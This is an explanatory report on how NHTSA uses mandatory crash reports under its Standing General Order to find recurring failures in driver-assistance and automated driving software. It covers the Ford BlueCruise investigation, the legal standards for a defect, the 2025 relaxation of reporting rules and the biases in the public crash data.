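# Finding recurring AI failures in mandatory incident reports: the US Standing General Order on vehicle automation

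## How vehicle regulators turn incident reports into defect findings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees motor vehicle safety. It can investigate a suspected fault in a car or equipment and order the manufacturer to carry out a recall, which means notifying owners and fixing the fault for free. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order 2021-01 (the Order) has required companies to report certain crashes in which software was doing some or all of the driving. Driving automation is AI software, so the Order provides a record of more than five years of how a regulator tries to find recurring failures in such software.

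In *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), a filing to justify renewing the Order, NHTSA expected to receive about 9,574 reports a year, counting updates. It estimated that three quarters of them would take an analyst about 15 minutes each and the rest an average of two hours each. In that time the analyst has to decide whether a crash deserves a closer look, partly by comparing it with other reports, because a collision that looks like bad luck on its own may not look that way alongside several similar ones.

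A car that can steer itself and hold its speed on a highway hits a van that has broken down in its lane. In another state, a car of the same model hits a stopped truck. A third car of that model drifts off a bend into a barrier. Each crash is an incident. The first two may share a mechanism, such as software that disregards stationary objects at high speed. If so, they form a failure class, a group of incidents that one fix could prevent because they share a mechanism. The barrier crash probably belongs to a different class, even though a table sorted by model and damage might group all three.

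At the start, nobody knows what mechanism caused the incidents. The analyst has only a signal, a pattern in reports that justifies investigation but does not yet establish a defect. The signal's strength depends partly on exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred, such as miles driven with the system on. Two similar crashes in a million miles would be alarming, but two in ten billion might well be fewer than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

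The driver's role also complicates defect findings. SAE, the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the distinction that matters for defect work is between Levels 2 and 3. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must supervise throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which are meant to do the whole driving task within a defined set of conditions, according to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's public page on the Order. When a Level 2 car hits a parked truck, the system has failed to stop and the driver has failed to step in. The manufacturer can then blame the driver, so the finding depends heavily on how far the law allows that argument.

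### From screening to recall

The agency's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) does this work. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the office had more than 90 staff, and its screeners reviewed incoming material every day. Screeners first discard material that cannot involve a vehicle safety defect, such as complaints about upholstery or road surfaces. Complaints about a particular make go to the division that handles that manufacturer, while statisticians in another division look for outliers in manufacturers' data. When a problem seems to recur, an investigator gathers the related reports and looks for more evidence in news stories, insurance records and vehicle auction sites.

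The investigator then places the suspected fault on a risk matrix. One axis is severity, which combines how bad the likely injury is with whether the driver would get any warning. The other is frequency, measured as a rate over a defined period. In the generic version, a fault that gives no warning and can kill is yellow at the lowest of five frequency levels and red at the other four. A fault that causes only minor injuries is yellow at the highest level and green at the rest.

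ODI counts incidents together only if they appear to involve what it calls a common fault condition, meaning the same or a similar part, failure mode and "conditions leading to failure." This is very close to a failure class, and the investigator has to define it before counting anything. The measured frequency will be too high if the grouping is too broad, and may never rise if it is too narrow. No fixed number of reports triggers an investigation, according to an archived agency page, *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*.

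The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation. ODI publishes a short statement of the suspected problem and sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter asking for technical documents and any related claims, complaints and incidents. If the answers don't resolve the question, ODI moves to an engineering analysis, in which it may test vehicles and ask other manufacturers about their vehicles.

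ODI's investigation of BlueCruise followed this process. BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 after learning of two fatal Mustang Mach-E crashes, and sent Ford an information request in June. According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), investigators combined Ford's answer with reports under the Order and complaints from owners. They found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of trouble without a crash, across BlueCruise cars and other Fords with similar systems. They then reviewed each crash using police reports, photographs and data from the cars where these existed.

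In both fatal crashes, the car was traveling at over 70 mph at night in hands-free mode and hit a stationary vehicle without the driver or the system braking first. The investigators found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two involving BlueCruise cars and two involving other Ford models with a hands-on system. In the non-crash reports, drivers often described braking hard because the cruise control had not slowed for a car ahead.

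The investigation also found a likely mechanism. Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approached at 62 mph or more, because the system might detect objects falsely at long distances. This cut-off suggests that the six collisions are a failure class and not just similar crashes. They may belong to more than one class, though, since ODI also suspected that the system performed poorly in bad light, and one fix might not cover both problems. In January 2025 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 129,000 cars. It planned to test the vehicles and study how well drivers respond when the system reaches its limits.

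Investigations that find a defect seldom end in a formal ruling. As evidence builds up, the manufacturer usually files a recall itself, which ODI records as an "influenced recall." If the company refuses, NHTSA can formally decide that a defect exists and order a recall, and the Justice Department can sue to compel one. Many recalls happen before any formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but needed only 88 formal investigations. NHTSA explained that it had begun to meet manufacturers regularly, and that they often agreed to a recall after informal discussion. The number of formal investigations is therefore a poor measure of how many faults the reports helped to find.

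After a recall, manufacturers must report for at least six quarters how many vehicles they have fixed. If the remedy looks inadequate, ODI can open a recall query. In 2024 it opened one on the rear-view cameras of 129,092 Ridgeline pickups that Honda had recalled in 2022. The agency closed that query without further action on September 22, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US closes rear-view camera probe into more than 129,000 Honda vehicles* (2026).

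Two years is a long time to investigate a camera, but delays are not unusual at ODI. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2023) audited ODI after a restructuring that began in 2016. It found that ODI had improved its processes but had missed its timeliness goals for all five types of investigation it examined, and did not consistently document the information it relied on. Delays are a particular problem with driving software because the manufacturer may replace the version under investigation several times before the case closes.

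### What counts as a safety defect

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gives NHTSA its powers over defects, but its definition of "defect" is nearly circular: the term "includes any defect in performance, construction, components, or materials." The courts had to work out what counts as a defect, and the leading case concerns truck wheels.

In the early 1960s General Motors (GM) built about 200,000 pickups with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. GM replied that owners had overloaded their trucks. A trial judge held that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause, and GM appealed. The D.C. Circuit took a middle position in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), holding that a vehicle or part is defective if it suffers "a significant number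 of failures in normal operation." Normal operation includes foreseeable carelessness by owners, such as some overloading, but failures from ordinary age and wear do not count. The government need not show why a part failed if the part should last as long as the vehicle. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that owners abused the product in ways it could not have foreseen. Some of the trucks had clearly been badly overloaded, so the judges sent the case back for GM to make that argument.

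A "significant" number of failures has to be more than trivial, but it need not be a substantial share of the vehicles on the road. A court may consider the failure rate, the rates of comparable parts and how severe the harm is, but the government does not have to prove any threshold rate. NHTSA can also argue that a defect exists from the number of failures alone, without identifying their cause. In an enforcement bulletin on automated technologies, NHTSA (2016) went further, treating software as motor vehicle equipment and arguing that the agency need not analyze the record of failures when it knows the engineering cause of a hazard. Under that argument, a software defect can exist before anything has gone wrong on the road.

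The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which generally means that a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths is likely. Courts have accepted less for grave hazards. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could start engine fires, even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was enough.

Under these rules, a handful of crash reports can lead to a recall even without mileage data. This suits NHTSA well, because the Order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. In practice, ODI still needs some idea of mileage to decide which signal to pursue first, and nobody can say whether one company's system is more dangerous than another's without mileage data.

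For Level 2 systems, the most important part of the doctrine is foreseeable carelessness. NHTSA took the view that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets a driver give up control but does not adequately allow for the distracted driver who must take it back. On this view, an instruction to watch the road is not a complete defense, much as the weight limits in the owner's manual were not one for GM. It is less clear how well this would hold up in court. The bulletin is guidance and does not have the force of law. A manufacturer in Ford's position could also argue that a cut-off like the one at 62 mph serves a safety purpose, since a car that brakes hard on a highway for an object that is not there creates its own hazard.

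### What NHTSA could learn before 2021

All of this assumes that ODI knows the automation was on when the car crashed. Before 2021, it often could not find this out from the sources it had.

Owner complaints were one of NHTSA's main sources of information about defects, at more than 6,000 a month by 2020. Anyone can file one online or by phone, describing the problem in their own words. This works well for a problem like a soft brake pedal. But after a crash, an owner may not know which of several systems was steering or braking, or may not think to mention it, and a driver who died cannot file a complaint. Company test fleets have no private owners to file complaints.

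Manufacturers also file early warning reports each quarter. These cover deaths and injuries blamed on a defect, along with warranty claims, property damage claims, customer complaints and field reports from dealers and staff. Death and injury claims include some detail, and manufacturers submit copies of certain field reports, but much of the rest is totals coded by component. An audit summarized in the National Law Review found that the reports used 24 broad categories and that manufacturers often filed similar problems under different ones. It also found that NHTSA did not consistently work out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defect, so the agency could not separate a real signal from random variation.

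Better statistics would not have helped much with automation. In its 2026 filing, NHTSA explained that early warning reports do not identify which vehicles have Level 2 systems or ADS. A fatal crash appears in these reports only if a third party has made a claim or alleged a defect, and a company that only operates automated vehicles may not have to file them at all.

Quarterly reports also come too late for a special crash investigation, in which an NHTSA team examines a single crash in depth. Such a team might establish that the system was on if the agency heard about the crash in time and the car had kept a record, but often there may be no record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, studied the two fatal BlueCruise crashes and pointed out that no federal rule requires Level 2 systems to record data during a crash (NTSB,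 2026).

When ODI opened its engineering analysis of BlueCruise, it listed four Mach-E crashes. All four were in reports under the Order, two were also in early warning reports, and none were in owner complaints. The Order captured more of these crashes than the older sources did, but that does not show that it brought the fatal ones to light. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other from NTSB investigators after a month, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Because the Order covers only crashes, the 2,004 non-crash reports in which ODI noticed the same trouble with stopped and slow vehicles must have come from Ford's files and from owners.

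## The Standing General Order: who must report, what and when

Ford had to report the BlueCruise crashes because NHTSA had put it on the list of companies covered by the Order. The 1966 Act lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions." In June 2021, NHTSA used that power to serve the Order on individual companies without first writing a regulation. It has amended the Order three times since. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028.

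The original list had 108 companies, including carmakers and robotics, electronics, AI, ride-hailing and software firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current list has 106, including carmakers such as Ford and Tesla, the driverless taxi companies Waymo and Zoox, suppliers such as Bosch and NVIDIA, and bus contractors such as Transdev. NHTSA revises the list as the market changes. Apple and the driverless taxi company Cruise were on the 2023 list but not the 2025 one, which added the developer Wayve. Car owners, independent dealers and start-ups that NHTSA has not yet added have no duty to report, even if they are testing cars.

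A carmaker is responsible for reporting on the vehicles it built, an equipment supplier on vehicles that contain its hardware or software, and an operator on the ADS vehicles it runs. Several companies may therefore have to report the same crash.

### What triggers a report

The Order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved without touching anything. For example, when a driverless taxi stops suddenly in a traffic lane and two cars behind it collide, the taxi counts as involved if it contributed to the collision or someone alleges that it did. The Order does not cover near misses, so there is nothing to report if everyone brakes in time.

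A crash is reportable only if the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. Attempts to turn the system on count too, even if the car rejected them. At 70 mph a car covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, so the window includes many crashes in which a person was driving at impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the Order, says the window is needed because the handover between system and driver takes time and the driver may be confused about which of them is in control. A manufacturer also cannot leave out a crash because its system switched itself off a second before impact.

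Deadlines run from the day a company has "notice" of the crash, which may be long after the crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call, even if the company hasn't verified it. Ford learned of one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes from a social media post, and under the current rules it would have had five days from then to report the crash. The one exception is a company that learns of a crash only from another company's report under the Order and has nothing materially different to add.

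This definition stops a company from delaying a report while it investigates, but it does not require the company to find out about crashes. After filing, a company must report certain new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more.

Companies must report the most serious crashes within five calendar days. For both ADS and Level 2 systems, these are crashes that killed anyone, sent anyone to a hospital for treatment, set off an air bag in any vehicle or involved a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user. Vulnerable road users are pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who is not inside a motor vehicle with at least four wheels. For ADS, the deadline also applies if any vehicle involved had to be towed away.

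ADS companies must also report less serious crashes, by the 15th of the month after they receive notice. These crashes qualify if the company reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that figure, they qualify only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or if it struck another vehicle or an object. This monthly requirement does not apply to Level 2 systems.

NHTSA designed the $1,000 rule to filter out cases in which another driver bumps into a stationary ADS vehicle, but it can also filter out crashes that the vehicle's software may well have caused. If a driverless taxi brakes hard for an object that is not there and the car behind runs into it, the company owes no report if the repairs cost $900 and nobody is hurt. NHTSA acknowledged that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but said that reports of "fender bender" incidents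 are less likely to give it anything to act on, and that it still receives reports of the worse cases.

That is probably right for a single bump. But fifty similar bumps involving the same software would be a useful signal, and NHTSA would now have to learn about them from complaints or the press.

A company that lacks some of the information by the deadline must file what it has and explain what is missing. For crashes on the five-day track, but not the monthly track, the company must then keep nine fields of the form up to date, including the severity of any injury, whether the automation was on, and the written narrative. Each update is due by the 15th of the month after the company receives the new information.

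Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, penalties for one late report would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, while penalties for 50 missing reports would reach it in about 100 days. NHTSA can also refer a company to the Justice Department, which can sue to compel an answer.

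### One crash under both sets of rules

On Tuesday, March 3, 2026, a car turns right on a city street at 20 mph and hits the corner of a parked van. Nobody seems to be hurt and no air bag deploys, but the impact bends a front wheel and a truck tows the car away. The damage comes to $6,000.

Suppose the car is a driverless taxi. Its operator learns of the collision within minutes through telematics, data a vehicle sends to its maker or operator over a mobile connection, so the operator has notice on March 3. The crash happened on a public road with the ADS on and ended in a tow, which puts it on the five-day track. The report is due on March 8, even though that is a Sunday, because this track has no weekend extension. If another company supplied the taxi's software, that company doesn't have to file a second report unless it has materially different information. If the car could have been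 driven away, the $6,000 in damage would have put the crash on the monthly track, with a report due by April 15.

On March 20 the operator receives a lawyer's letter claiming that an ambulance took the taxi's passenger to a hospital. Injury severity is one of the nine fields, so the operator must send NHTSA an update by April 15.

If a private owner were behind the wheel of a similar car with a Level 2 system steering, the manufacturer would have nothing to report, even if it learned of the crash that evening. The tow-away trigger and the monthly track apply only to ADS. Even $60,000 in damage would not require a report if nobody went to a hospital, no air bag deployed and no vehicle struck a vulnerable road user.

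The lawyer's letter changes that, because a trip to a hospital also triggers reporting for Level 2 crashes. If the letter reaches the manufacturer on March 20, a report is due by March 25, 22 days after the crash. This assumes that the manufacturer has some reason to think the system was on. If the letter doesn't mention the system and the car sent no data, NHTSA may never hear of the crash.

### How the requirements have loosened

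Earlier versions of the Order treated the two cars alike. If both companies had notice on the day of the crash, both would have had to report by March 8 under the 2023 rules and by March 4 under the 2021 rules.

The 2021 rules appear in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which moved reporting to a web portal but kept the original criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) gave companies more time to report crashes whose only trigger was a tow or an air bag. It also added the rule that a failed attempt to turn the system on counts as use. In a law firm briefing, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, Walters and Watkins (2023) wrote that the amendment addressed industry concerns and formalized some requirements NHTSA already applied in practice. The 2025 amendment kept the basic structure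 but significantly eased some obligations, according to another law firm's summary, Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies named | 108 | About 114 | 106 |
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in any way | 1 day if involved in any way | 5 days if struck |
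| Air bag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, all crashes | Monthly, subject to the $1,000 rule |
| Scheduled update | Day 10, after every one-day report | Day 10, after every one-day report | None |
| Updates for new information | Any material change | Any material change | Nine fields, five-day reports only |
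| Month with nothing to report | Report still due | Report still due | No report |
| Several companies, one crash | Each reports | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |

At the end of 2021, NHTSA (2021) explained that it had set the one-day deadline to get prompt notice of any crash that might justify immediate follow-up, and that the ten-day update gave companies more time to gather the details. In its 2026 filing, NHTSA explained why it had dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, and some had argued that the rush made reports less accurate. The agency's own follow-up often did not start for several days. NHTSA added that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the formal report.

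Letting a report arrive the following week did little harm if nobody at NHTSA would have acted on it sooner. Relying on phone calls is riskier, because they are voluntary, only "most" companies make them, and a company with something to hide is the least likely to call. Even with a legal deadline, NHTSA has had trouble getting complete and timely reports from Cruise and Tesla. The agency also defended the five-day limit on the ground that valuable information could be lost without it.

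The case for dropping duplicate reports is stronger. When a developer, an operator and a carmaker all reported one crash, analysts sometimes had to work out whether each report described a new incident. NHTSA found that the extra reports had little investigative value. Dropping them may still have removed a chance to spot discrepancies between companies' separate accounts of a crash. The second company now has to file only if it has materially different information, and it may not know exactly what the first one told NHTSA.

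The 2025 amendment also ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed that they had no new information. These reports were tedious, but NHTSA could penalize a company for filing a false one. Now, a company that files nothing may have had no crashes, may not know about crashes that happened, or may be breaking the rules.

Of the 2025 cuts, the end of tow-away reports for Level 2 systems probably matters most for finding failure classes. NHTSA said of the cuts in general that it wanted to concentrate on the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews. It kept the tow-away trigger for ADS because those systems have more control over the driving. But the same fault can kill someone in one crash and only leave the car needing a tow in another, depending on speed and luck. Six tow-away reports alongside one fatal crash would give an analyst a pattern to investigate, which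 the fatal crash alone may not. The narrower rule on vulnerable road users has a similar effect. A crash in which a cyclist swerves to avoid an automated car and falls, without being hit or going to a hospital, no longer triggers a five-day report.

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. At the agency's average labor cost of $126.29 an hour, this saves the industry about $1.5 million a year. The remaining cost is about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. These figures are rough, because the estimate allows two hours for each report, while the notice NHTSA drafted for the form itself gives 30 minutes. They also leave out the strain of keeping people on call, which was the companies' main complaint about the one-day rule. Still, the cost looks small for an industry that includes most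 of the world's large carmakers, and it is a weak reason to collect less.

### The 2026 renewal

The Order runs until 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires this approval, which usually lasts three years. OMB last gave it in March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing it and received fourteen. Four came from the same person, and the others came from two state transportation departments, insurance researchers, carmakers, consumer advocates, small companies and other individuals.

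Most comments supported renewal. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators represents the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles. In a draft of its comment, it described the Order as the main structured way for NHTSA to get timely, mandatory data on these systems. Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work. Most commenters also wanted changes, but NHTSA made none of them.

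Consumer Reports, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (a trade group for carmakers) and the start-up Robo Shepherd raised objections about the definitions of "crash" and "notice." Robo Shepherd's chief executive asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics (Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*). NHTSA replied that it had made the definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would not have to judge which incidents deserved a report. It also said that information from any source counts as notice, not only telematics. This covers the information a company has, but does not address manufacturers whose cars send back very little.

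One commenter wanted to remove Level 2 systems from the Order. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations and the technology was still changing. The BlueCruise investigation, which drew on such reports, supports this decision. NHTSA also declined to write separate rules for commercial ride-hailing, which would have meant redesigning the system around different uses.

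The Alliance asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA kept calendar days, replying that companies could file early to avoid a weekend deadline and add details in later updates. It also kept the 30-second window, partly to keep trends comparable with earlier years, but invited more research on it.

Other commenters wanted NHTSA to collect near misses, mileage or detailed traffic data, or to have companies' reports independently checked. The agency mostly answered that this would add to the reporting burden, and that it could request further information in a follow-up investigation. It argued more convincingly that independent checks would delay the reports, which the Order is meant to produce while the evidence is fresh.

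The promise of follow-up is less satisfying, because an analyst may need some of that information, especially mileage, to suspect a problem in the first place. NHTSA may be willing to accept this gap because it regards the Order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to compare technologies.

OMB's approval of the reporting requirement also appears to have lapsed during the renewal. In March, NHTSA described its request as an extension of a currently approved collection, but in May it asked for a "reinstatement" of a previously approved one, although it still called the approval current in its supporting statement. The government cannot penalize companies for ignoring a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a company that failed to report a crash during a gap might have a defense. Companies nevertheless kept reporting, and NHTSA's public data files ran to the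 middle of May. Comments to OMB on the revised request were due in late June.

NHTSA plans to turn the Order into a regulation, which would not need reissuing every three years, but has been slow to do so. In *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, written when the Order was due to expire in April 2026, the law firm Honigman expected a proposal that November. According to Sidley, NHTSA's published plans in spring 2025 still included a rule that would largely codify the Order and might widen its scope. In May 2026 the agency was still "planning a rulemaking" and told commenters that they might be able to argue about scope again if it published a proposal. Until it does, NHTSA can change the requirements by issuing another amendment, as it did in 2025.

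In July 2026 the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda also lists a possible rule on testing ADS performance. NHTSA would use the rule to identify ways to predict and track safety outcomes. The rule might eventually give the agency the comparisons between systems that it does not want the Order to provide, but it would begin with a request for public comment and is probably years from producing data.

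### Who reads the reports

The 9,574 reports NHTSA expects each year come to about 38 per working day. Screening them takes about 6,582 hours a year at the review times the agency assumes. A full-time federal employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, so this is work for about 3.2 people, or slightly more after allowing for vacations and training. NHTSA puts the labor cost at about $708,000. An office of ODI's size should easily be able to handle this first-pass screening.

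The total depends heavily on how many reports need a longer review. If half of the reports took two hours, rather than a quarter of them, the work would rise to about 10,770 hours, or 5.2 people. The number of reports could also grow. NHTSA's estimate for Level 2 crashes already allows for wider use of the technology. The agency first thought this estimate was high, but after more months of data it found that the estimate matched the number of reports it was receiving.

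About 5,500 of the expected reports, more than half, concern ADS, even though millions of cars on the road have Level 2 systems. This is partly because the rules for ADS are stricter and partly because ADS companies usually know at once when one of their vehicles has hit something. About 2,600 of the ADS reports are monthly reports on less serious crashes. Analysts therefore spend a disproportionate amount of time on the systems that are easiest to observe, which may not be the ones that cause the most harm.

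Screening is probably not the main bottleneck. The inspector general found in a 2023 audit that ODI was missing its deadlines at the investigation stage. NHTSA's estimate covers only the time to read individual reports and leaves out any work after an analyst decides that a crash deserves more attention. NHTSA says in its filing that the data may reveal common patterns across crashes, but it sets aside no separate hours for searching the thousands of reports already on file for them.

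## What the crash files leave out and how that distorts counts

Researchers outside the agency can also search the reports, because NHTSA publishes them monthly as spreadsheets. The first release, in June 2022, covered 130 crashes involving ADS and 392 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare manufacturers' safety. A company's count is accurate only if the company heard about every reportable crash, reported each one once and filled in the form correctly. Some errors raise the counts and others lower them, by amounts that vary by company.

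### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Telematics was a source for 258 of the first 392 Level 2 crashes, and complaints or legal claims were a source for 139, according to CarExpert's *Tesla accounts for most US driver assist crashes but there's a caveat*. The figures add up to more than 392 because a report can cite several sources.

Tesla gets more data from its cars than most manufacturers, but it still misses crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of the agency's investigation into Tesla's Level 2 system Autopilot, reports that Tesla largely receives crash data only when a pyrotechnic device has fired, meaning a small charge that inflates an air bag, tightens a seat belt or lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian. Nationally, air bags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021. To send the data, the car also needs a cellular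 connection and an antenna that has survived the impact.

Tesla can learn of more than 18% of its crashes, because seat belt charges can fire without an air bag and owners and lawyers also contact the company. Many of the other 82% would not be reportable for a Level 2 system. The gap matters most for crashes that put someone in the hospital or hit a cyclist without setting off a charge. It may also matter for the most violent crashes, which can destroy the antenna. Tesla's count is therefore too low, and the missing crashes are not a random sample.

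Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that ODI questioned relied mainly on customers filing claims to learn of crashes. Ford collects data from its cars, but NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that Ford's telematics do not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as air bag deployment. Ford had set up its programs to evaluate its own system, not to detect crashes for the Order, which helps explain why it learned of a fatal crash from social media. The NTSB concluded that the Level 2 database is probably missing some of these crashes.

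Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. Company A's cars send crash alerts, so it learns of 90. Company B relies on customer complaints and learns of 20. The public files then show 4.5 times as many crashes for A, although the true numbers are equal.

Dividing crash counts by mileage would not correct this. If each fleet drove 50 million miles with the system on, the true rate would be 2 crashes per million miles for both companies, but the rate calculated from the files would be 1.8 for A and 0.4 for B. If B then fitted its cars with crash alerts, its reported rate could more than quadruple without any change in safety.

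Missing reports also distort the mix of crashes. Suppose 10 of each company's 100 crashes caused serious injuries, and both companies learned of all 10 because the victims sued. Serious crashes would make up 11% of A's reports, close to the true 10%, but half of B's. If the same fault caused five crashes in each fleet, ODI would probably receive four or five reports from A and one from B. It might then investigate A but treat B's crash as bad luck.

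ODI knew about this problem when it investigated Autopilot. NHTSA said it did not rely on simply comparing Tesla's report counts with other companies', and also looked at how each crash happened, including how long a hazard was visible. It found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla had not learned about through telematics. Examining how crashes happened protects against blaming a company for having better data, but it can't reveal a fault in a fleet that produces hardly any reports.

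### Estimating the missing crashes

Two incomplete lists of the same crashes can give an estimate of how many crashes are on neither. Ecologists use the method to count animals, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. The formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the total number of crashes, n1 and n2 are the numbers on the two lists, and m is the number that appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m / n2) should be about the same as the share of all crashes that the first list contains (n1 / N). Rearranging gives the formula.

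Company B knows of 20 crashes. Suppose state records independently identify 30 crashes of B's cars with the system on, and 6 crashes are on both lists. The company knew about 6 of the state's 30, or 20%, so its 20 crashes are probably about 20% of the total, which would be about 100. The two lists together contain 44 different crashes, which leaves an estimated 56 that neither recorded.

The estimate is too low if severe crashes are more likely to reach both lists. Suppose that 20 of B's 100 crashes are severe. The company's list includes 16 of the severe crashes and 4 of the minor ones, while the state's includes 18 severe and 12 minor. The lists are as long as before, but the expected overlap rises from 6 to 15, and the estimate falls from 100 to 40. Estimating severe and minor crashes separately could correct this in principle, but the expected overlap among minor crashes is less than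 one, too small to support an estimate.

By contrast, matching errors usually raise the estimate. If an analyst overlooks two of the original six matches because the vehicle number is missing or the company has redacted the street name, the estimate rises from 100 to 150.

The estimate is even less reliable when both lists come from the same source. ODI's four Mach-E crashes were all in reports under the Order, and two were also in early warning reports. Ford filed both sets of reports, so a crash it never heard about would be in neither. Even if there were such crashes, the formula would still give 4 × 2 / 2 = 4, which suggests that none are missing.

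For Level 2 systems, the main obstacle is finding a usable second list. Police crash records do not show whether automation was on, as *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out. An analyst could ask the manufacturer, but the list would then lack the independence that the method needs. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to record the system's status in a crash, which would give investigators another way to learn whether it was on. The method is easier to apply to driverless taxis, because police can usually see that nobody is driving, but the taxis' operators already know about most of the crashes.

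In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) of the news site Electrek matches Tesla's reports under the Order to local news about fatal crashes by comparing city, vehicle, time and outcome. This can identify the crash behind a redacted report. But because the search starts from the reports, it cannot show how many fatal crashes were never reported under the Order.

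### Errors in the reports that do arrive

Companies must report a crash even if the use of automation is only alleged, so a first report can be wrong about whether the automation was on. Counts that include unverified reports can therefore be too high. In the Autopilot investigation, ODI set aside 81 of 956 alleged Autopilot crashes because the system was unrelated to the crash or not fully engaged.

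Crash reports can also make crashes look milder than they were. A car can automatically send its maker data within minutes showing that an air bag deployed, but not that the driver later went to a hospital. The company does not have to ask. NHTSA expects updates for only about 9% of five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes, so the first report will usually be the only one.

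Missing fields are a related problem. Only 98 of the first 392 Level 2 reports included information on injuries, and 11 of those 98 (11%) alleged a serious injury or death. The share of all 392 crashes that were serious could have been anywhere from 3%, if none of the other crashes was serious, to 78%, if all of them were, though it was probably much closer to 3% than to 78%.

Narratives are an unreliable way to fill such gaps. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the narratives of ADS reports and judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. The form recorded an air bag deployment in 112 of the crashes. The model wrongly judged 20 of these too minor to report, each time because the narrative did not mention the air bag. Searching only the text will therefore undercount serious crashes.

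The wording of narratives can also favor the companies that write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other one. The model classified only 7 of these the same way based on the narratives, although Jang had instructed it to ignore fault and use only the geometry.

Duplicate records inflate crash counts. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that 1,692 records of crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. Some of the extra records were updates, while others came from a second company reporting the same crash. For example, General Motors, which owned Cruise, duplicated Cruise's reports.

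Transdev, which supplied Waymo's test drivers, filed duplicate reports of Waymo crashes during supervised driving but not during driverless trips, so a raw count exaggerates how many of Waymo's crashes happened with a person supervising. NHTSA gives each incident an identifier to help researchers link such reports. Jang found that it linked most duplicates from different companies, leaving only five pairs to merge by hand, although Teoh and colleagues thought it linked only reports from the same company. The 2025 amendment should make duplicates rarer.

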